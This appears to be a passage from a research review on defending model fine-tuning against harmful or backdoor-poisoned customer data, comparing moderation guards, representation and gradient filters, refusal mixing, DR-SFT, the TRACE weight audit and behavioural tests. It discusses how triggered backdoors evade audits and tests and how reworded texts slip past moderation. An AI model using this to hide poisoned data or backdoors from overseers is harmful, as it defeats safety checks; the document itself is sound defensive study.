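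Applied to a file of 100,000 examples with 100 harmful ones, the published rates give:

| Guard | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | False flags | Precision | Harmful examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 90% | 1% | 999 | 8.3% | 10 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (larger version) | 90.4% | 3.5% | 3,497 | 2.5% | 10 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 89.4% | 14.8% | 14,745 | 0.6% | 11 |
| Llama Guard 4 (English) | 69% | 11% | 10,989 | 0.6% | 31 |
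| Llama guard with reasoning | 76.9% | 15.3% | 15,285 | 0.5% | 23 |
| Llama guard without reasoning, at 1% false alarms | 40.0% | 1% | 999 | 3.8% | 60 |
| LeanGuard, at 1% false alarms | 44.8% | 1% | 999 | 4.3% | 55 |

The best catch rates match the assumed rate, but they come with many more false alarms. Deleting everything that YuFeng-XGuard flagged would remove about 15% of the customer's data, and reading all the flagged examples would take a person about 124 hours instead of nine. The guards held to a 1% false-alarm rate miss more than half of the harmful examples. With 1,000 harmful examples, each figure in the last column would be ten times as large.

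With a false-alarm rate of 3.5% per example, a rule that rejects any file containing a flagged example would reject 83% of wholly benign files even if each had only 50 examples.

These rates may overstate false alarms on ordinary customers' data. Test sets often include benign text that resembles harmful text, and a shop's customer-service replies should be easier to judge. HERALD's false-alarm rate averaged less than 1.5% over seven ordinary benchmarks. Mistakes in test labels also distort the rates. When the HaloGuard researchers corrected for them, the larger version's miss rate fell from 9.6% to 3.4%, because most of the items counted as misses were not harmful. Its false-alarm rate fell only to 2.6%. At the corrected rates, it would miss about 3 of the 100 harmful examples and wrongly flag about 2,600 benign ones.

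On some kinds of text, a guard can catch more than 90% of harmful items with a false-alarm rate close to the one assumed. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma-2B blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. But *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items in a broader test, and Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses. Because a guard's error rates vary with the kind of text, a provider can't safely assume that published rates will hold for a customer's file.

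Commercial moderation services vary just as much. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on violations of rules drawn from more than 150 policy documents in areas such as finance, law and social media. Depending on the area, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught between 27.1% and 79.7% of violations, OpenAI's newer moderation service caught between 0.1% and 46.9%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught at most 13.2%. Many of these rules cover harms, such as unfair hiring, that a general service may not be designed to detect, so the results are a poor guide to how well these services catch requests for help with violence. They are more relevant to a customer whose file contains bad financial or legal advice.

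OpenAI's service can also flag benign examples while missing every harmful one. Egler and colleagues ran it on their test datasets for *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). One dataset mixed 1% harmful examples into HelpSteer, an ordinary collection of requests and answers. The service flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage on the question of what death is, but none of the harmful examples. At that rate, a provider who deleted every flagged example from a file of 100,000 would lose more than 10,000 benign ones and keep all 1,000 harmful ones. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had designed the harmful examples to look harmless. On the medical queries, the service had almost no false alarms but caught only 46% of the harmful ones.

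### Errors that occur together

Most of the averages in this arithmetic hold even if the classifier's errors are correlated. If it misses 10% of harmful examples, it leaves an average of 10 out of every 100 in the data. The probabilities for whole files are less reliable because they assume that the errors are independent.

Duplicates are the simplest exception. A classifier normally classifies identical texts the same way. If a file contains 25 copies of one harmful example and the catch rate is 90%, there is a 90% chance that none of the copies remains and a 10% chance that all 25 do. The average number remaining is still 2.5, but the file never ends up with two or three copies. Harmful examples from a single website or author may also tend to be caught or missed together.

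False alarms can cluster too. Suppose that one customer in 20 works on sensitive subjects, as clinics and police forces do, and that a classifier wrongly flags 2% of those customers' examples and none of anyone else's. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If errors were independent, a rule that rejects any file with a flagged example would reject 99.3% of benign files with 5,000 examples. Here it rejects only 5%, which makes the rule look far more practical, but it rejects virtually every file of that size from the customers who work on sensitive subjects.

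Combining several guards also helps less when their errors are related. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful examples would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with four guards that read text and three monitors that read a model's internal activity. He set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 benign requests. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed the same harmful requests more often than independent errors would predict.

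Using more monitors also adds false alarms. Karne looked at 344 harmful requests that a model refused in one wording but answered in another. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108, but it had a 1.8% false-alarm rate, and the best single monitor missed only 116 at that rate. When Karne held the combined false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged a request if either monitor in a pair flagged it, no pair did better than the best single monitor.

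Wording was one reason the monitors made the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught between 15% and 94% of harmful requests with the same intent, depending on how they were worded. Harmful examples written by one person may share a style, so the classifier could catch nearly all of those in a file or very few. A published catch rate is even less reliable when the writer is trying to avoid detection. Kang and colleagues altered harmful texts to get past moderation. Five leading guards had all caught the original texts, but they missed between 20% and 93% of the altered versions.

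The harmful examples that remain after filtering are therefore not a random sample, and they may do more or less damage than average. All seven of Karne's monitors caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. If the same holds for training data, the filter would tend to leave examples of requests that the model already answers, and training on these might weaken its refusals less than training on the removed examples would. But the remaining examples could do more damage if they teach the model to answer a kind of request that the provider's other filters also miss. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on harmful examples that a guard misses and another on an equal number that it catches, each mixed with the same benign data.

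## Tests of filters, audits and safer training at low harmful shares

A guard classifies a training example by its text. A provider can also use the model itself to estimate what it would learn from an example, to limit what training changes, or to check its weights and behaviour after training. Researchers have tested all these kinds of defence, but often with no harmful data or with far more than the 25 examples in 5,000 that Bowen and colleagues used.

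### A filter based on internal representations

As a model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a representation. Choi and colleagues built their filter on the idea that harmful examples have unusual representations. They take one representation per example, from the point where the answer begins, and subtract the average over the whole dataset. They then find the direction *v* along which the results vary most, and score example *i* by how far its centred representation *z* lies along that direction:

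$$s_i = \langle z_i, v\rangle^2$$

The filter removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold, which they chose with the help of 100 labelled examples.

At a 10% harmful share, the lowest tested, filtering lowered the rate of harmful answers from 35.2% to 27.6%, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it to 32.8%. The model's answers to benign questions stayed as similar to the reference answers as before. Removing the examples that Llama-2 labeled harmful when asked directly about each one made no difference at this share.

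The filter is much worse at identifying harmful examples than these results suggest. At a 30% share, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The filter's precision and catch rate imply that it flagged about 980 of the 3,000 examples, of which 530 were harmful. It therefore missed 370 harmful examples and flagged 22% of the benign ones. At the same rates, filtering a file of 5,000 examples with 25 harmful ones would remove about 1,070 benign examples and leave 10 harmful ones.

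The rates would probably be worse in such a file, because the filter derives its direction from the file itself. If the averages of the harmful and benign examples are a distance *d* apart, a harmful share *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance along the line between them. That is 0.09*d*² at a 10% share but 0.005*d*² at 0.5%. Differences in subject or style among the benign examples could easily add more variance than that, and the filter would then remove unusual benign examples instead of harmful ones.

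### Ranking examples by their likely effect

Other filters compare each example with fixed references. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LARF, which looks for benign examples that weaken refusals. LARF first finds the layer that most influences refusals. It scales each layer's weights up or down by 10% or 20% and counts how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding instructions the model refuses. In Llama 3, scaling layer 13 changed the count most.

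They then pair 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, pair the same requests with refusals, and average the representations of each set at the chosen layer. An example with representation *r* gets the score

$$\text{score}=\cos(r,\,r_{\text{comply}})-\cos(r,\,r_{\text{refuse}})$$

Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised attack success on one benchmark from 3.5% to 39%, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 0%. The high-scoring answers were often long and written as lists.

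Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, rank examples by how far they would push the model towards compliance. They subtract the average representation of refusals from that of compliant answers to get a compliance direction *v*. The score is

$$\text{score}=(h_{\text{target}}-h_{\text{own}})\cdot v$$

where *h*_target represents the answer in the dataset and *h*_own the model's own answer to the same request. To avoid generating an answer for every example, they approximate *h*_own with the representation at the end of the request.

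They removed the top-ranked 20% of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and fine-tuned on the rest. Attack success on a set of direct harmful requests was:

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
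| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |

(For Qwen2.5 on Dolly, two rows of the published results repeat figures for Llama 3, apparently by mistake.)

The filters helped in every case, but Llama 3 still complied with most harmful requests after training on filtered Dolly data. The smaller training set explains little of the benefit, since an older gradient-based filter removed just as many Alpaca examples and left Llama 3.1 at 58.25%.

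Li and colleagues found smaller gains on data for specific tasks. They removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples and compared the results with those from removing 2,000 at random. For Llama 3.1, attack success fell from 14.50% to 10.25% after training on programming, but didn't change after training on mathematics. Task scores stayed within about 1%. They acknowledge that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety.

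Reddy and colleagues rank examples by their gradients, which they compute only for the last four layers to save time. Processing their whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Removing the highest-ranked 20% of examples largely preserved the trained models' abilities, and sometimes improved them.

A ranking by content can find some of the same dangerous examples, but it's less reliable at finding safe ones. In the DataShield experiments, Llama 3's attack success reached 82.5% after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard 3 rated most unsafe, compared with 37% for random examples. But it was still 66.75% after training on the 1,000 rated safest. With DataShield's ranking, attack success was 91% for the examples ranked most unsafe and 2% for those ranked safest.

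### Ranking when harmful examples are rare

The tests of LARF and DataShield used benign collections with no harmful examples added, so they don't show where either filter would rank 25 harmful examples among 5,000. In principle, rarity should affect these filters less than the filter by Choi and colleagues, because an example's score doesn't depend on the rest of the file. Both filters use compliance with harmful requests as their reference, so plainly harmful examples should score high, but bad medical advice or code with a backdoor might not.

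Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 of secure code. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers from a model that the insecure code had already misaligned. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

A filter's AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful examples are, but its practical usefulness does. At an AUROC of 0.865, a harmful example outranks 86.5% of benign ones on average. In a file with 25 harmful examples and 4,975 benign ones, about 670 benign examples would therefore rank above each harmful one on average. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, removing the top-scoring 20% of the file would catch about 19 of the 25 harmful examples at an AUROC of 0.865 and about 8 at 0.604. Removing only the top 1% would catch five or six,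 even at the higher AUROC.

Removing most of the harmful examples may not be enough if the damage depends on how many remain. On the curve that Souly, Rando and colleagues fitted for Llama, cutting triggered examples from 100 to 25 in a dataset of 10,000 lowers attack success only from 86% to 70%. To get that reduction, a provider would have discarded a fifth of the customer's data. The insecure-code test also required a misaligned model to supply the harmful answers, and a provider wouldn't have such a model before training on a new customer's file.

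### Mixing in refusals

A provider can add harmful requests paired with refusals instead of removing examples. Earlier researchers rewrote such refusals to resemble the customer's task, had the model rephrase them in its own style, or generated new ones. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in randomly chosen pairs from public safety datasets improved safety substantially for some combinations of model, task and safety dataset but reduced it for others.

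The same team, which also developed DataShield, suspected that the model learned nothing new from many refusals. They divided harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired every request with the same refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered led to lower attack success in all three models they tested.

DataRx turns this into a ranking. For a request and answer *d*, the refusal score is the average over the model's *L* layers of

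$$\cos\left(h^{l}(d),\,C^{l}_{\text{refuse}}\right)-\cos\left(h^{l}(d),\,C^{l}_{\text{comply}}\right)$$

where *h* is the representation at layer *l* and the two *C*s are the average representations of known refusals and compliant answers. DataRx computes this score for the refusal in the safety dataset and for the model's own answer to the same request. It selects the examples with the largest gap, which are those where the model most needs correction.

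The team fine-tuned Llama 3 on seven benign tasks, each with 1% extra safety examples. Average attack success was 59.23% when they chose these examples at random and 13.70% when they used DataRx. But the task data contained no harmful examples, so this result is about protecting refusals from ordinary fine-tuning.

Refusals should also help against a few harmful examples because, unlike ordinary benign data, they train the model to respond differently to the same kind of request. If a file of 10,000 examples contains 25 harmful ones and no refusals, adding 100 refusals of similar requests reduces compliant answers from 100% to 20% of the file's answers to such requests, although the refusals make up only about 1% of the file.

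Refusals in the fine-tuning data lose most of their protective effect when the harmful examples contain a trigger. If every triggered request in the data has a compliant answer, adding refusals of requests without the trigger still leaves 100% of triggered requests answered. In experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues, Llama learned to comply with triggered requests even though the data included matching refusals.

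### Limiting what the model learns from harmful text

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents dual-reference supervised fine-tuning (DR-SFT), a method for handling harmful material hidden in benign tasks. DR-SFT keeps every example but reduces how much the model learns from the harmful parts.

The method needs two reference models. One is the original safety-trained model, and the other is a copy that the provider deliberately makes unsafe by training it on 2,500 harmful examples. For each token of a training answer, the provider compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If the unsafe copy finds the token much more likely, the token is probably part of a harmful answer. With the settings in the paper, training multiplies the usual update for that token by approximately

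$$w=\min\left(1,\ \frac{2\,p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}}+p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)$$

When the safe model and the unsafe copy give a token the same probability, *w* is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If the safe model gives it a 2% probability and the unsafe copy gives it 20%, *w* is about 0.18.

An and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with school mathematics as the benign task, and compared it with two older methods. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data, and limits how far the weights can move. Constrained SFT limits how far the model's token probabilities can move from those of the original model.

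| Method | Attack success, 1% modified | Maths score, 1% modified | Attack success, 5% modified | Maths score, 5% modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.8% | 73.8 | 51.5% | 74.7 |
| Lisa | 28.7% | 72.4 | 39.3% | 72.1 |
| Constrained SFT | 27.2% | 71.8 | 36.4% | 72.5 |
| DR-SFT | 16.3% | 72.6 | 29.6% | 72.9 |

At a 1% share, DR-SFT roughly halved attack success, to 16.3%, and lowered the mathematics score by 1.2 points. The older methods reduced attack success much less and lowered the mathematics score slightly more. Some of the remaining attack success may not come from the harmful material. When the team fine-tuned the same model on chat summaries alone, attack success was 20.5% with ordinary training and 14.2% with DR-SFT.

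Rarity shouldn't weaken this defence, because *w* for a token doesn't depend on how many other examples are harmful. The unsafe copy does affect *w*, though. When An and colleagues trained a Llama-2 copy on 250 harmful examples instead of 2,500, attack success in a test on plain harmful data rose from 14.3% to 19.8%. If a customer's file contains a kind of harm that the copy never learned, the two references may not differ on it, in which case training will proceed as usual. The protection also varied between models. In a test on heavily modified chat summaries, DR-SFT lowered attack success for Gemma-3-4B only from 90.0% to 75.4%.

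Preparing the references takes little compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, training the unsafe copy took about a minute on four H200 processors, and computing the probabilities for about 8,000 examples took another minute. However, the provider has to keep a deliberately unsafe model secure.

DR-SFT also weakened triggered behaviour without using information about the trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning on one heavily modified dataset, Llama-2 complied with 85.5% of triggered requests and 1.8% of others. DR-SFT reduced compliance with triggered requests to 26.3%. The reduction was smaller with harmful examples from a different collection, from 74.8% to 49.1%. Neither result shows how well the method works against triggers when only 1% of the data is harmful.

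### Auditing the change in weights

After training, a provider can inspect the weights without running the model. The audit tool TRACE, from *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, gives each model a score, *s_H*. The score is high when the change in the model's weights is more like the change from harmful training than the change from training on refusals or ordinary tasks.

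Bao and colleagues measured how well this score separates models with some harmful training from models with none. Each dataset had 100 examples, so a 1% share is a single harmful example, which training processed about 16 times. The AUROC is an average over four base models. The last column is a rough calculation that again assumes bell curves of equal width:

| Harmful share | AUROC | Harmful models caught if 1% of benign models are flagged |
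|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | about 7% |
| 2% | 0.843 | about 18% |
| 5% | 0.995 | about 91% |

TRACE separates harmful models from benign ones almost perfectly when 5% of the fine-tuning examples are harmful. But at 1%, a provider that tolerates few false alarms would miss most of the harmful models. These results come from only ten models of each kind per base model, so the detection rates are uncertain.

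Larger datasets may make low shares easier to detect, because the same share contains more harmful examples. In the tests with 10,000 examples, the average score rose with each increase in the harmful share from 0% to 10%, including the increase to 0.5%. But each share had only three models, too few to estimate how often TRACE would flag a benign model.

The audit doesn't change the model, so it doesn't make the model less useful. The provider has to train reference models for each base model, and four to eight of each kind gave nearly the same accuracy as 16. Changing the learning rate or training length can shift all the scores up or down, although their order stays almost the same. If customers choose those settings, a single threshold could therefore flag too many models or too few.

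TRACE failed to detect backdoored models. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when a trigger was present, poisoning between 1% and 50% of the training data. The AUROC was 0.232, which is worse than guessing, because clean models usually scored higher than backdoored ones. When 25% or 50% of the data was poisoned, every backdoored model scored below every clean one.

Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the average AUROC to 0.721. The results ranged from 0.990 for Qwen to 0.563 for OLMo, which is little better than guessing. With eight backdoored references instead of 24, the average was about 0.35. The added references used the same trigger and the same kind of toxic data as the models under test. A provider facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't have such closely matched references, so its AUROC would probably be lower than 0.721.

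### Behavioural tests and missing triggers

A behavioural test puts requests to the fine-tuned model and judges its answers. It works well when fine-tuning has weakened refusals in general, whether the data was harmful or benign. Even a test with 50 prompts would normally detect the 38-point difference that Bao and colleagues found for Llama at a 1% harmful share.

The same kind of test can miss a backdoor almost completely. Bao and colleagues trained four models on 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger, but 0.3% to 0.5% of answers to clean prompts were toxic. Testing more clean prompts would measure that low rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

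A provider can improve its chances of finding a trigger by attaching harmful test requests to system prompts and phrases from the customer's training data, since a trigger has to appear there for the model to learn it. This would also help find triggers that nobody planted, such as the coding prompts that exposed conditional misalignment.

Rarity limits this approach too. If 20 of 100,000 examples contain the trigger and the provider builds 1,000 tests from randomly chosen examples, the chance that at least one test contains the trigger is about 18%. Even then, probably only one test would contain it, and the provider could easily dismiss a single harmful answer among 1,000 as the judge's error.

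### Defences that cover each other's gaps

The defences are most useful together when they fail for different reasons. This table gives a judgement based on the experiments and on how each method works:

| Defence | A few plain harmful examples | Benign data that weakens refusals | Unknown trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARF or DataShield | Probably helps | Helps, often not enough | Doubtful |
| DataRx | Probably helps | Helps a great deal | Little protection |
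| DR-SFT | Helps | Helps, varies by model | Helps, but leaves some of the behaviour |
| TRACE | Weak at 1%, strong at 5% in small datasets | Probably misses it | Fails without similar references |
| Behavioural test | Detects it if the prompts cover the harm | Detects it | Usually misses it |

TRACE and behavioural tests complement each other for harmful examples without triggers. A behavioural test may leave out the kind of harm that a customer's data taught, while TRACE doesn't depend on test prompts. But TRACE treats ordinary task training as harmless, so it could give a low score to a model that lost its refusals through benign data. A behavioural test would catch that model. Even together, the two methods can miss harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger.

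DR-SFT and per-example moderation may both miss a new kind of harm, because DR-SFT's unsafe copy and the moderation guard both learned from known harms. DR-SFT can still reduce the effect of harmful text that a guard misses. Ranking by effect differs more from moderation, since it can flag benign-looking examples that a guard would accept, but removing a fifth of every file is a large loss for customers with little data.

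For triggers, the most promising combination is DR-SFT followed by further training. DR-SFT limits what the model learns from the harmful text, and later training can weaken what it still learns, although some backdoors have survived later safety training. A provider would have to add this stage after training on the customer's data, because benign data does much less against a trigger when it is mixed into that data. The provider would also need to check that the model still performs the customer's task.

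A customer who collected harmful examples by accident usually needs less protection. Without a planted trigger, adding well-chosen refusals to the training data can counteract the harmful examples, and a behavioural test can show whether it did. The test should use different requests from those in the added refusals, because a model may refuse familiar requests and still answer other harmful ones. It should also include the customer's own system prompt, because the model may behave differently with it.
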